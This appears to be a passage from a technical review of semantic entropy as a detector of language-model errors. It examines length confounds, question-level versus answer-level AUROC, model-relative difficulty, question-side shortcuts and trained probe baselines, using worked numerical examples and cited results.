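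A limit on output length probably explains the answer lengths in the detailed condition. Chat models usually write several paragraphs when asked for a comprehensive answer, but three quarters of these answers were no longer than about 213 characters, or some 40 words. A cutoff at about 50 tokens would leave most answers close to 200 characters long, with a little variation because tokens differ in length. Wrong answers given without a length instruction also cluster towards this length. The paper mentions no such limit and doesn't give a unit for these lengths, so this is an inference.

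If there was a length limit, wrong answers might have been longer than right ones without it, even though the measured lengths were equal. The limit could also have lowered accuracy, because a model that starts with background information may be cut off before it reaches the answer.

The researchers interpret the experiment in two conflicting ways. In the main text they conclude that length "appears to be a contributing causal factor". In an appendix they argue that it is "not a direct causal factor" but a consequence of how the model reasons. (The main text of an earlier preprint includes only the repetition test, so they seem to have added this experiment later.)

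The appendix is closer to what the experiment supports. The questions were the same under every prompt, so the instructions changed the measured accuracy, by 9.3 points between the first and the last. But they also changed the length, content and style of the answers, and perhaps how many were cut off. The researchers also suggest that short answers are more accurate because the model follows the brief prompt more reliably when it is confident. This could explain why short answers are more often right under any one prompt, but not why accuracy differs between prompts.

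Their example in the appendix is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, making the output longer and often more accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked two models reasoning this way to keep each step under ten tokens, and responses that broke the limit had 11 to 25 points lower recall. Writing out steps can therefore help a model to answer, even though unusually wordy reasoning can still be a sign of error.

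The researchers didn't compare semantic entropy's performance across the four prompts, which would have been the most informative test. With the brief prompt, its AUROC for Mistral on TriviaQA was 0.765. If the AUROC stayed near this value under the detailed prompt, where length barely predicts correctness, length could not explain semantic entropy's success.

A fall towards 0.5 would be harder to interpret, because long answers that agree on the main point can still end up in separate groups. A researcher could avoid this by extracting the short answer from each long response before grouping. The closest evidence is Braun and colleagues' comparison at similar length, in which most of the length was reasoning.

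### Ambiguous questions and misleading context

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the questions instead of the instructions. They had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions in two ways. The ambiguous version was more indirect or open-ended, and the distractor version began with two or three sentences of misleading context. Mistral answered the original questions and both rewrites with examples in the prompt.

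| Version of the question | Accuracy | Mean length, correct | Mean length, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.664 | 29.0 | 66.3 |
| Distractor context | 0.671 | 33.2 | 76.9 |
| Ambiguous | 0.564 | 48.4 | 83.6 |

Ambiguity lowered accuracy by 10 points and made both right and wrong answers longer. The extra length can't explain much of the lost accuracy, because ambiguity added only about 22 characters averaged over all answers, whereas dropping the instruction to be brief in the first experiment added about 77 and lowered accuracy by only 6.3 points. More likely, ambiguity separately makes answers longer and errors more common. In a dataset that mixes clear and ambiguous questions, length would then predict errors partly because ambiguous questions tend to get longer answers.

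Some of the lost accuracy may not reflect real errors. The rewriting prompt specified ambiguously worded questions that a knowledgeable person could still answer correctly, but the researchers don't report checking that each new question had only one good answer. Questions with several good answers, like the one about bridges in Paris, would lead to some correct answers being marked wrong. They would probably raise semantic entropy too, though the researchers didn't measure it here either.

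The distractor context made answers about 6 characters longer on average and barely changed accuracy, with a difference of 0.7 points that is well within sampling error. The researchers conclude that the model can filter out misleading context, but their distractors may have been weak. They say the added paragraph contains the correct answer among misleading details, but in their rewriting prompt they ask only for false or misleading information. In their example, the question is who won the 2007 Women's World Cup. The context lists Brazil, Japan and Norway as possible winners and then states that a different team won, which rules out three wrong answers.

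### Subtracting the length trend from a score

Vashurin and colleagues propose a correction that tries to remove the artifact and keep the signal. Their method, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, starts by fitting a straight line that predicts an uncertainty score u from the length L of the output:

û = αL + β.

The corrected score is the residual u − û, which measures how uncertain an output is compared with others of the same length. This version needs no correctness labels. The researchers use it for translation, where output length depends mostly on the source sentence and has little to do with quality.

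Where quality does depend on length, the residual would lose real signal. The researchers therefore fit a second line to a quality score, such as accuracy, on labelled examples:

q̂ = δL + γ.

They then put this trend back by treating low quality as high uncertainty:

corrected score = u − û − q̂.

For example, suppose û = 0.5 + 0.02L. An output of 10 tokens with a score of 0.9 has a residual of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and an output of 40 tokens with a score of 1.2 has a residual of 1.2 − 1.3 = −0.1. The longer output had the higher score but looks more certain after this adjustment. If quality also falls with length, with q̂ = 0.95 − 0.015L, subtracting q̂ from the residuals gives corrected scores of 0.2 − 0.80 = −0.60 and −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45. The longer output again looks less certain, which matches its lower expected quality.

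Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on eight translation datasets, on news summaries and on school arithmetic, using models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They discarded the most uncertain outputs first and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved. A score of 0 means the ordering is no better than random, and 1 means it is perfect. The table shows the average gain in this score from the correction. Translation quality was measured with COMET, an automatic metric.

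| Uncertainty measure | Translation | Summaries | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sequence probability | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word overlap among samples | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The arithmetic results show why the second line matters. Harder problems need longer solutions, so accuracy falls with length. Negative sequence probability already rises with length, and the correction replaces this trend with a similar one. Perplexity falls with length when it should rise, so the correction improves it a good deal.

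The method assumes linear trends, and the user has to know whether quality depends on length in a given task. In translation tests, curved trends had no consistent advantage over linear ones.

They tested neither semantic entropy nor closed-book question answering, in which a model answers from memory. Their closest measure to semantic entropy is word overlap among samples, which also scores disagreement between several outputs. It gained almost nothing except on summaries. Semantic entropy might gain little too, although it correlates fairly strongly with length for Mistral.

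The residual alone could predict errors in trivia less well than semantic entropy does. When all the samples agree, semantic entropy is 0 and the residual is −αL − β. If semantic entropy rises with length overall, this residual is lower for longer answers. Among these questions, the longest answers would therefore be ranked as the most certain, although long answers are more often wrong.

Adding back the quality trend could correct this, but only with good labels. If the labels came from ROUGE-L, the trend would include ROUGE-L's penalty on long answers and restore the artifact. Even with a judge's labels, the corrected score equals u − (α + δ)L minus a constant, so it ranks answers by a weighted combination of semantic entropy and length. A higher AUROC would show that this combination predicts errors better, but not whether length helped because the model was unsure, the answer contained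 more claims or the question was hard.

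## Why one score per question can only rank questions

Semantic entropy gives each question a single value, whichever answer the researcher grades. In the earlier Canberra example, the entropy is 1.03 nats whether the graded answer is Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne. The score therefore can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question. All its success in the standard test comes from ranking questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong.

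Soon after the first paper on semantic entropy, *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguished uncertainty, U(x), which depends only on the question x, from confidence, C(x, s), which depends on both the question and a particular answer s. It criticised Kuhn and colleagues, among others, for using measures of uncertainty such as entropy to predict whether a particular answer is correct, and reported that confidence predicts this more reliably. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a large part of the field still treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as roughly interchangeable.

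The samples also contain information about individual answers. The share of samples in each group could serve as a confidence score, with 0.5 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.2 for Melbourne, which would rank the correct answer first. Entropy reduces these shares to one number, which doesn't show which answer had which share. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) predicts a distribution over answer meanings, then uses the distribution's entropy to score the question and the likelihood of a given answer to score that answer.

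### Pairs from the same question and pairs from different questions

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of reasoning models, divides the pairs of wrong and correct answers behind an AUROC into those from the same question and those from different questions:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC,

where λ is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. The formula holds for any score, because the average over all pairs is the weighted average of the two groups.

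A score that is the same for every answer to a question ties on every same-question pair, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. The standard test grades only one answer per question, so it has no same-question pairs, λ is 0, and the pooled AUROC equals the between-question AUROC. The test therefore can't show whether any score, even one from a detector that examines the graded answer closely, separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

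Suppose a model answers half the questions in a dataset correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a score only separates the easy questions from the hard ones, as in the earlier example with error rates of 80% and 20%. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the score would order them correctly with probability 0.81 and tie with probability 0.18, so its AUROC would be 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Yet it would contain no information about an answer beyond which question it belongs to.

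*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with several answers per question. A model answers two questions ten times each, and gets nine answers right on the first and one on the second. The 10 right and 10 wrong answers make 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 18 of these pairs, both answers belong to the same question, so a score that is constant within each question ties. It can order 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly. The within-question AUROC is 0.5, the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988, and the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

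Grading more answers per question hardly changes the pooled AUROC when there are many questions. If each of N questions has the same number of graded answers, and p is the share of correct answers to a question, then

λ = mean of p(1 − p) / (N × p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the average of p over all questions. This is never more than 1/N. With 400 questions, at most 0.25% of the pairs come from the same question, so raising the within-question AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add no more than 0.00125 to the pooled figure. Researchers who want to know about single answers have to report the within-question AUROC separately.

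Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had made the same point in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, with an example in which 95% of answers to easy questions and 5% of answers to hard ones are correct. A confidence score that is always 0.95 on the easy questions and always 0.05 on the hard ones is perfectly calibrated, because its values match how often the model is right, but it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. They cite the 2023 paper on semantic entropy as an example of an evaluation that compares different questions.

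There is also a limit to how well a score of this kind can predict errors. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and one answer is right and the other wrong. The odds that the wrong answer belongs to the first question are (1 − p₁)p₂ to p₁(1 − p₂), so the first answer is more likely to be the wrong one exactly when p₁ is lower than p₂. As Bulut points out, no score that depends only on the question can therefore do better than one that is always higher for the question the model gets right less often.

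Semantic entropy therefore cannot have a higher AUROC than the model's true error rate on each question, except by luck. A finding that these error rates predict mistakes better than semantic entropy does would follow from the arithmetic, so it would not count against semantic entropy. The more informative questions are how close semantic entropy comes to this ceiling and whether a simpler score comes equally close.

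### Difficulty for the model and difficulty for people

A question can be difficult for a particular model or for people. Model-relative difficulty is one minus the probability that the model answers the question correctly. Difficulty for people might be the level a textbook or competition assigns to the question.

The difficulty of a question can differ greatly between models. Bulut gave 89 mathematics problems to two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B, and sorted each model's results into categories such as unsolved or solved almost at once. Only 42 problems fell into the same category for both models. A predictor based on the human difficulty level, the topic and simple features of the text had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out problems for Gemma but 0.69 for Ministral. These AUROCs are imprecise because they come from 16 and 17 runs.

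Model-relative difficulty also depends on the sampling temperature. A model that gives "Canberra" in half of its samples at a temperature of 1 will give it nearly every time at 0.1, so the question's difficulty falls from 0.5 to almost 0. If the most likely answer were "Sydney" instead, the difficulty would rise towards 1. The standard test uses the entropy of high-temperature samples to predict whether the model's most likely answer is correct, which is related to how often its samples are correct but differs from it.

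Model-relative difficulty is arguably not a confound. A confound has to be something other than what the researcher wants to measure, and many researchers, such as Kossen and colleagues, want semantic entropy to measure something close to a model's chance of getting a question right. If a question has only two possible answers and the model is usually right, the entropy falls steadily from 0.69 nats when the model is right half the time to 0 when it is always right. Semantic entropy then ranks such questions by difficulty because both depend on the model's chance of being right.

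The complaint makes sense only against a stronger claim about what semantic entropy measures. The decomposition rules out the claim that it detects whether the model is unsure of the particular answer it has just given, because every answer to the question gets the same score. Farquhar and colleagues suggested another claim, that language models have some sense of their own ignorance, but model-relative difficulty is a serious alternative. A system could draw varied and often wrong answers at random from poorly learned facts, even if nothing in the system represented how reliable it was. Taubenfeld and colleagues argue similarly that well-calibrated scores don't prove that a model can assess its own answers.

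Even the weaker claim has a rival explanation, which is how hard people find the question. Questions that people find hard may be worded more vaguely or require more steps. These features could make a model's answers more varied and its errors more common, without the model's uncertainty linking the two. If semantic entropy predicted correct answers only for this reason, a researcher could make the same predictions from the question's text.

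But what makes a question hard for people can also make a model uncertain. If few documents mention a fact, both people and models may fail to learn it, and the model's answers will vary in meaning because it doesn't know the fact. Semantic entropy would then measure the model's uncertainty correctly. To separate the two possibilities, a researcher could compare questions that the model gets right equally often. If semantic entropy still rose with difficulty for people among these questions, the model's success rate could not explain the rise.

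### Where entropy and model-relative difficulty come apart

Semantic entropy depends on how the samples are spread across meanings, while difficulty depends only on how many are correct. The table gives both for several sets of ten samples, with difficulty estimated as the share of wrong answers.

| Ten sampled answers | Model-relative difficulty | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer ten times | 0 | 0 |
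| The same wrong answer ten times | 1 | 0 |
| Correct eight times, one wrong answer twice | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Correct twice, one wrong answer eight times | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Correct five times, one wrong answer five times | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Correct five times, five different wrong answers | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Ten different correct answers | 0 | 2.30 |

The two measures differ most when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that semantic entropy is zero in this case. It records token probabilities as a second signal, because a model can assign a low probability even to an answer it always gives.

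Questions with several valid answers produce the opposite mismatch. Lin and colleagues give the example of the year the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that gives each year half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The question's difficulty for that model is 0 if the grader accepts both years and 0.5 if the reference lists only one. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) examines the general case of adequate answers that differ in meaning.

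The mismatch causes a practical problem when researchers convert entropy into confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) defines confidence as 1 when the entropy is zero, falling towards 0 as the entropy grows. A model that knows many bridges in Paris would then appear to have little confidence when asked to name one.

How well semantic entropy predicts errors therefore depends on whether the model's wrong answers agree with each other. In the earlier dataset, the model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it only ever gives one wrong answer to each question, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 for both kinds of question, so the entropy is always 0.33 nats and its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead spreads its errors on the hard questions evenly over nine wrong answers, the entropy of those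 questions rises to 2.30 nats and the AUROC to 0.90, even though their difficulty has not changed.

A high AUROC for semantic entropy therefore means that the model's answers are usually more scattered on questions it often gets wrong than on questions it gets right. Difficulty alone doesn't guarantee this pattern. The pattern fits the view that many errors are arbitrary, but questions with several good answers could also produce it, so we can't tell from the AUROC why the answers scatter.

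Predicting errors and measuring uncertainty can require opposite scores. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer, a good measure of its uncertainty should be close to 0, while a good predictor of errors should be high. A difficulty score that predicts errors on such questions better than semantic entropy does isn't necessarily a better measure of uncertainty.

### How other scores perform within a question

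Experiments by Bulut and by Zhou and colleagues show how much a score can achieve in practice by ranking questions. They test scores other than semantic entropy, so they can't show how much of semantic entropy's success depends on any particular kind of difficulty.

Bulut built a predictor that scores each attempt at a problem by the share of the model's other attempts at that problem that were correct, without using the attempt itself. On 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published detectors that use a reasoning model's internal state. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by a Llama model, its AUROC was 0.917.

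For 92% of the mathematics problems, the predictor was based on only one other attempt. When a score is whether another attempt was correct, its AUROC is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation in correctness between two attempts at the same problem. An AUROC of 0.873 therefore implies a correlation of roughly 0.75, which means that about three quarters of the variation in correctness was between problems and the rest was between attempts at the same problem. Computing the predictor requires knowing which of the other attempts were correct, so it is a benchmark, not a practical error detector.

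Bulut then reconstructed a published probe, a linear classifier that reads a model's internal state after the first four tokens of its reasoning. The data were a 7-billion-parameter model's 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On a pool of eight attempts per problem, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within single problems, its AUROC averaged 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) across the 22 that had enough right and wrong attempts to test. The probe had learned to detect hard problems and could not predict which attempts at a problem would fail.

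The internal state may still contain information about a single attempt. When Bulut trained separate probes for each problem, three of the 22 problems had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. These three contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter than the right ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. Length was also a sign of error in the trivia experiments, but there the longer answers were more often wrong.

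Zhou and colleagues studied token-level certainty, which measures how strongly a model favours its most likely next tokens. They tested five reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics questions and one set of graduate-level science questions. They used AUROC for comparisons within a question. For comparisons between questions, they used the probability that the question with the higher share of correct answers also has the higher average certainty, counting ties as half.

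Their best-performing type of certainty, the gap between the model's scores for the first and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged 0.615 within questions and 0.740 between them. The between-question figure was higher in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and type of certainty. These two figures measure slightly different things, so the researchers also calculated the AUROC separately for same-question pairs, where it was 0.583, and different-question pairs, where it was 0.801. Different-question pairs made up 99% of the total, so the weak result within questions hardly affected the pooled AUROC, which was 0.799.

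Part of the advantage came from questions that a model always or never answered correctly, which can count only in comparisons between questions. When Zhou and colleagues removed them, the between-question figure for the same type of certainty fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and the remaining lead of 0.051 was no longer clearly different from zero. This is a reason for caution about the size of the gap, though most question sets include such questions, and ranking them correctly also counts toward semantic entropy's measured performance.

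Certainty over roughly the first 1,000 tokens already ranked questions well but was close to chance at separating answers to the same question. Certainty near the end of the response separated them better. This may explain why Bulut's probe found so little after four tokens, when the model was still far from an answer.

Scores based on the complete answer are better at ranking answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues had nine models judge their own responses to mathematics and reasoning questions. The probability that the model assigned to a response being correct, a form of P(True), was higher for the correct response in 62.3% of same-question pairs. A plain yes-or-no judgement favoured the correct response in only 52.2% of pairs, the lowest of the four methods compared, even though it was the best calibrated across questions.

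Semantic entropy outperformed P(True) in the *Nature* comparison, but it gives only one score per question, so it can't help pick the best of several answers to the same question. P(True) scores a particular answer, so it could still be the better choice for that task.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, tested semantic entropy on ten graded answers per question. Its pooled AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63 across two models and four question sets, well below the figures in *Nature*. The answers came from a form of beam search, which may suit semantic entropy less well than independent samples. They left semantic entropy out of their within-question results because any method with one score per question gets an AUROC of 0.5 there by construction.

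Sharma and colleagues trained three detectors on models' internal states. On questions not used in training, the detectors had within-question AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.88. The internal states therefore seem to contain information about whether a single answer is correct, which semantic entropy can't use because it gives one score per question. However, the correctness labels came from ROUGE-L and another automatic similarity score. A bias against long answers in these labels could raise the AUROCs even within a question, because answers to the same question can differ in length.

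If a score varies between answers to the same question, a researcher can grade many answers per question and measure the within-question AUROC. Semantic entropy gives all those answers the same score, so its within-question AUROC is always 0.5. A researcher can instead test whether it improves a predictor that already uses some information about the question's difficulty. Bulut ran a test of this kind for signals from the first 512 tokens of a model's reasoning. Adding them to a predictor based on the question raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 (95% interval for the gain: −0.05 to +0.17). The held-out set had only 33 runs, too few to rule out a moderate gain, so a useful test of semantic entropy would need far more questions.

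## How far the question alone predicts the error

The wording of a question can predict many of a model's errors. On six question sets, a small text model predicted Llama 3 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, without access to Llama's internal state or answers. The upper end of that range is above the 0.79 reported for semantic entropy in *Nature*, though the questions were different. The text model did much worse on topics absent from its training data.

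Farquhar and colleagues present semantic entropy as a way to identify the questions a model is likely to get wrong. If the wording of a question predicted these errors equally well, semantic entropy's AUROC would be poor evidence that the sampled answers reveal anything about the model. A direct comparison is hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from other predictors.

### What the predictor can see

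A question-only predictor might use the question's text, including its topic and format. It might use the popularity of the people, places and works that the question names, measured for instance by Wikipedia page views. Or it might use the model's internal state after it has read the question and before it starts to answer.

A question's text and the popularity of its subject are the same whichever model answers, but the internal state differs between models and may show whether a particular model has learned the fact. If a predictor based on the internal state matched semantic entropy, both might be measuring the model's uncertainty. A match from a predictor based on text or popularity would be a more serious challenge to semantic entropy.

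Even a text-only predictor learns about the model during training, because its labels record which questions that model got wrong. It can learn that the model often answers history questions incorrectly, but it cannot detect whether the model has learned a particular fact about Abraham Lincoln.

### Shortcuts in the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that researchers often credit a model with awareness of its own knowledge when a detector has only learned to recognise certain kinds of question. They describe three main shortcuts:

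- A model may know some topics much better than others. On ParaRel, a set of factual prompts from 31 domains, Llama 3 8B answered nearly everything correctly in some domains and almost nothing in others.
- Some formats are easier to guess. On Mintaka, a set of varied factual questions, Llama got 73% of yes-or-no questions right, but only 55% of questions about a named entity and 40% of questions about a number.
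- The reference may list only one of several correct answers. ParaRel asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine.

Semantic entropy isn't trained on correctness labels, so it can't learn these patterns the way a trained detector can. But the format of a question can affect it directly. Suppose a model has to guess the answers to two questions. The first is a yes-or-no question, so the sampled answers can form only two groups. The entropy is therefore at most 0.69 nats, and a guess is right about half the time. The second question asks for a name, so ten guesses could give ten different names, with an entropy of 2.30 nats, and nearly every guess would be wrong. Semantic entropy would correctly rank the second question as more likely to be answered wrong, but only because it has more possible answers.

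This could have affected the *Nature* result to some extent. Kossen and colleagues report that BioASQ, one of the five question sets in that study, contains many yes-or-no questions and that such questions generally have lower semantic entropy.

An incomplete reference answer can also inflate semantic entropy's AUROC, as in the example of the bridges in Paris. Differences between topics are less of a problem, because if a model knows little history, its answers to history questions should vary more, and a measure of its uncertainty should be higher for them.

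Seo and colleagues make a similar criticism of SelfAware, a dataset for testing whether models can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable for every model, however much the model knows about mountains. A predictor could therefore do well using the question alone. The same objection applies to the test Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend, which checks whether uncertainty is higher for questions without an answer.

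### How well the text predicts errors

Seo and colleagues propose the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) to measure the combined effect of all such shortcuts. They use sBERT, a text model with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into an embedding, then train a small neural network to predict from the embedding whether Llama will answer correctly. The AQE is the network's AUROC on new questions. They chose a very small text model because it can recognise a topic or format but stores few facts.

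Next, they train a network of the same design on Llama's internal state just before it answers. They subtract the AQE from this network's AUROC and interpret the difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

They also tested Llama's confidence, measured by the average probability of its most likely first tokens when it is prompted for a one-word answer. With an ordinary prompt, the first token often repeats part of the question. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B. HotpotQA's questions require facts about more than one subject, and in Explain, the model has to describe a named subject. "New topics" means that the training and test questions came from different domains.

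| Question set | Text only (AQE) | One-word confidence | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.641 | 0.720 | 0.757 |
| Mintaka, same restriction, new topics | 0.616 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.806 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.738 | 0.732 |
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.692 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.731 | 0.703 |
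| Explain | 0.694 | 0.629 | 0.847 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.686 |

The paper gives HotpotQA's AQE as 0.701 in one table and 0.684 in another. The lower figure is probably a copying error, since it matches the value for another dataset, HaluEval. On SimpleQuestions, which has no restricted version, the AQE was 0.681.

The text-only predictor relies on topic and format. On ParaRel, its AUROC falls from 0.826 to 0.576 when the test questions come from new domains. On HotpotQA, it falls from 0.701 to 0.554 without the comparison questions, which ask for a yes-or-no answer or a choice between two options. With the larger Llama 3 70B, the ParaRel AUROC falls from 0.860 to 0.533.

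Seo and colleagues tested trained probes and token confidence, but not semantic entropy. One-word confidence is the closest substitute in their study, because it comes from the model's own probabilities and needs almost no training. The text-only predictor beats it by 0.13 on ParaRel and 0.07 on Explain, but loses in the other seven rows of the table. The result of a comparison with semantic entropy could therefore also depend on the question set.

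Testing on new topics would not be enough to control for topic in such a comparison. It stops a trained predictor from using what it has learned about particular topics, but the test set still mixes easy and hard ones. Semantic entropy needs no training on those topics, so their differences in difficulty can still raise its AUROC. A researcher would have to calculate the AUROC separately within each topic and average the results, as Braun and colleagues did for answers of similar length.

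### Why the two contributions don't add up

Subtracting the AQE measures the model's self-awareness only if the contributions of the question and the model add up:

AUROC(both) ≈ AUROC(question) + AUROC(model).

AUROCs can't simply be added, because a useless predictor has an AUROC of 0.5 and two of them would add up to a perfect 1. Adding only the amounts above 0.5 also fails. On ParaRel, the text-only predictor is 0.326 above chance. Llama's confidence with an ordinary prompt, which Seo and colleagues think contains little information about the question, is 0.210 above chance. The sum is 0.536, but no predictor can be more than 0.5 above chance. When Seo and colleagues combined confidence with the internal state, the AUROC was 0.888, or 0.388 above chance.

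A factor's apparent contribution also depends on what information the predictor already has. Seo and colleagues present the AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, which normally averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They use only the order in which information about the model is added last. If confidence stands for that information, it adds 0.062 on ParaRel when added last and 0.210 when added first, for an average of 0.136. This is only a rough illustration, because the internal state contains more than text and confidence.

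AUROC also leaves less room for improvement when it is already high. In the normal model used earlier for length, d measures how far a score separates right and wrong answers. Two scores that are independent among the right answers and among the wrong ones have a combined separation of

d = √(d₁² + d₂²).

Suppose a signal from the model has an AUROC of 0.71 by itself. Adding it to a text-only predictor raises the AUROC by about 0.04 (to 0.86) if the predictor starts at 0.826, and by about 0.15 (to 0.72) if it starts at 0.576.

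Seo and colleagues found that the internal state's lead over text on ParaRel grew from 0.06 to 0.13 when they moved to new topics. They conclude that the probe uses more information about the model once the shortcuts are gone. The example shows that the lead could grow this much even if the probe used exactly the same information about the model in both cases.

The difference still usefully estimates how much the internal state adds to this particular text-only predictor. On the four unrestricted sets in the table, the internal state adds between 0.06 and 0.15. Some of this gain may come from the question itself, since sBERT is small and may miss features of the text that Llama encodes.

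### The internal-state baseline in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues' comparison included a trained error predictor that they call embedding regression. It is a logistic regression that uses the model's final hidden state (the internal state at the last layer) to predict whether the model answered correctly. They based it on an earlier method that fine-tunes a whole language model on questions to predict whether it would get them right.

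Their article doesn't specify whether they read the hidden state before or after the answer, so embedding regression may not predict from the question alone. The choice may not affect its performance much. Kossen and colleagues trained similar probes for correctness, which performed about as well on the state before a short answer as on the state at its end.

Embedding regression had an average AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy, when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. It did worse when the researchers trained it on a different dataset, though the article shows this drop only in a chart, without giving the number. Semantic entropy needs no training, so its AUROC is the same in both cases.

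Semantic entropy's lead of 0.103 over embedding regression is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regression had little training data. Farquhar and colleagues trained it on 400 questions per dataset, while the hidden state of even their 7-billion-parameter Llama has 4,096 dimensions. Seo and colleagues trained their internal-state probes on 5,575 to 8,000 questions per dataset, and the probes reached 0.77 to 0.89 on familiar topics. The two studies used different models and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but embedding regression might have come closer to semantic entropy with more training data.

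This also weakens the inference in *Nature* that arbitrary errors make up a large part of models' mistakes. That inference is based partly on embedding regression doing worse than semantic entropy, even though embedding regression can also detect consistent errors. But embedding regression may have done worse only because it had too few examples to learn from.

Later papers also compare semantic entropy with trained predictors. *SeSE* (2025), which proposes another measure of uncertainty, includes both embedding regression and semantic entropy among its baselines. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy was the best single method on all four performance measures for TriviaQA and BioASQ, ahead of trained probes. This suggests that semantic entropy can compete with trained detectors, but neither embedding regression nor the probes test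 how well the question's text alone predicts errors.

### Predicting semantic entropy before the model answers

Kossen and colleagues showed that a model's internal state predicts semantic entropy before the model starts writing its answer. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a logistic regression, which they call a semantic entropy probe, to predict the group from the internal state.

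When the probe read the state at the end of a short answer, its AUROC in the later layers was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. When it read the state just before the answer, its AUROC was only slightly lower. (These AUROCs measure how well the probe separates high from low entropy, not right from wrong answers.)

Semantic entropy depends only on the question and the model, apart from chance variation in the samples, so it should in principle be predictable before the model answers. It is more surprising that a simple linear classifier can predict it. This fits the idea that the model represents its own uncertainty, but the classifier could also be detecting the kind of question. Kossen and colleagues suspect that this happened with Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, where AUROC was very high even in the early layers. They point out that detecting yes-or-no questions would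 be enough to do well there.

They ran another experiment to check that the probe wasn't relying only on such patterns. They gave Llama 2 7B the same TriviaQA questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never seen a passage in training. (It read the state at the end of the answer in this experiment.)

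The drop in semantic entropy matters more here than the probe's success. The questions stayed the same, so a score based only on their topic, format or popularity would not have changed. Semantic entropy must therefore respond to something else, such as whether the model has the information it needs. But the experiment doesn't show how much this contributes to AUROC in the standard test, where the questions differ and none comes with a passage.

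Kossen and colleagues also compared semantic entropy probes with probes trained directly on correctness. The two detected errors about equally well on familiar question sets. On unfamiliar sets, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher on average, depending on the model and answer length. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that the correctness probes learn which subject areas have high or low accuracy in the training data, much like the shortcuts that Seo and colleagues describe. Entropy calculated from samples detected errors better than either probe but required about ten times as much computation.

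### Baselines from text and popularity

Question features developed for other purposes could form a good text-only baseline. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) uses such features to help decide when a model should look up outside documents. They include the type of question, the number of steps needed to answer it, and the minimum, maximum and mean page views of the entities it names. Another feature is the number of facts about those entities in Wikidata, a public database. A researcher could train a model on these features to predict correct answers and compare it with semantic entropy on the same graded answers.

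Models have fewer chances to learn facts about obscure subjects, so if a subject's popularity predicted errors as accurately as semantic entropy did, both could be reflecting the model's uncertainty. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) studies how popularity relates to a model's accuracy and confidence, but it measures confidence by the average token probability of one answer, not by semantic entropy.

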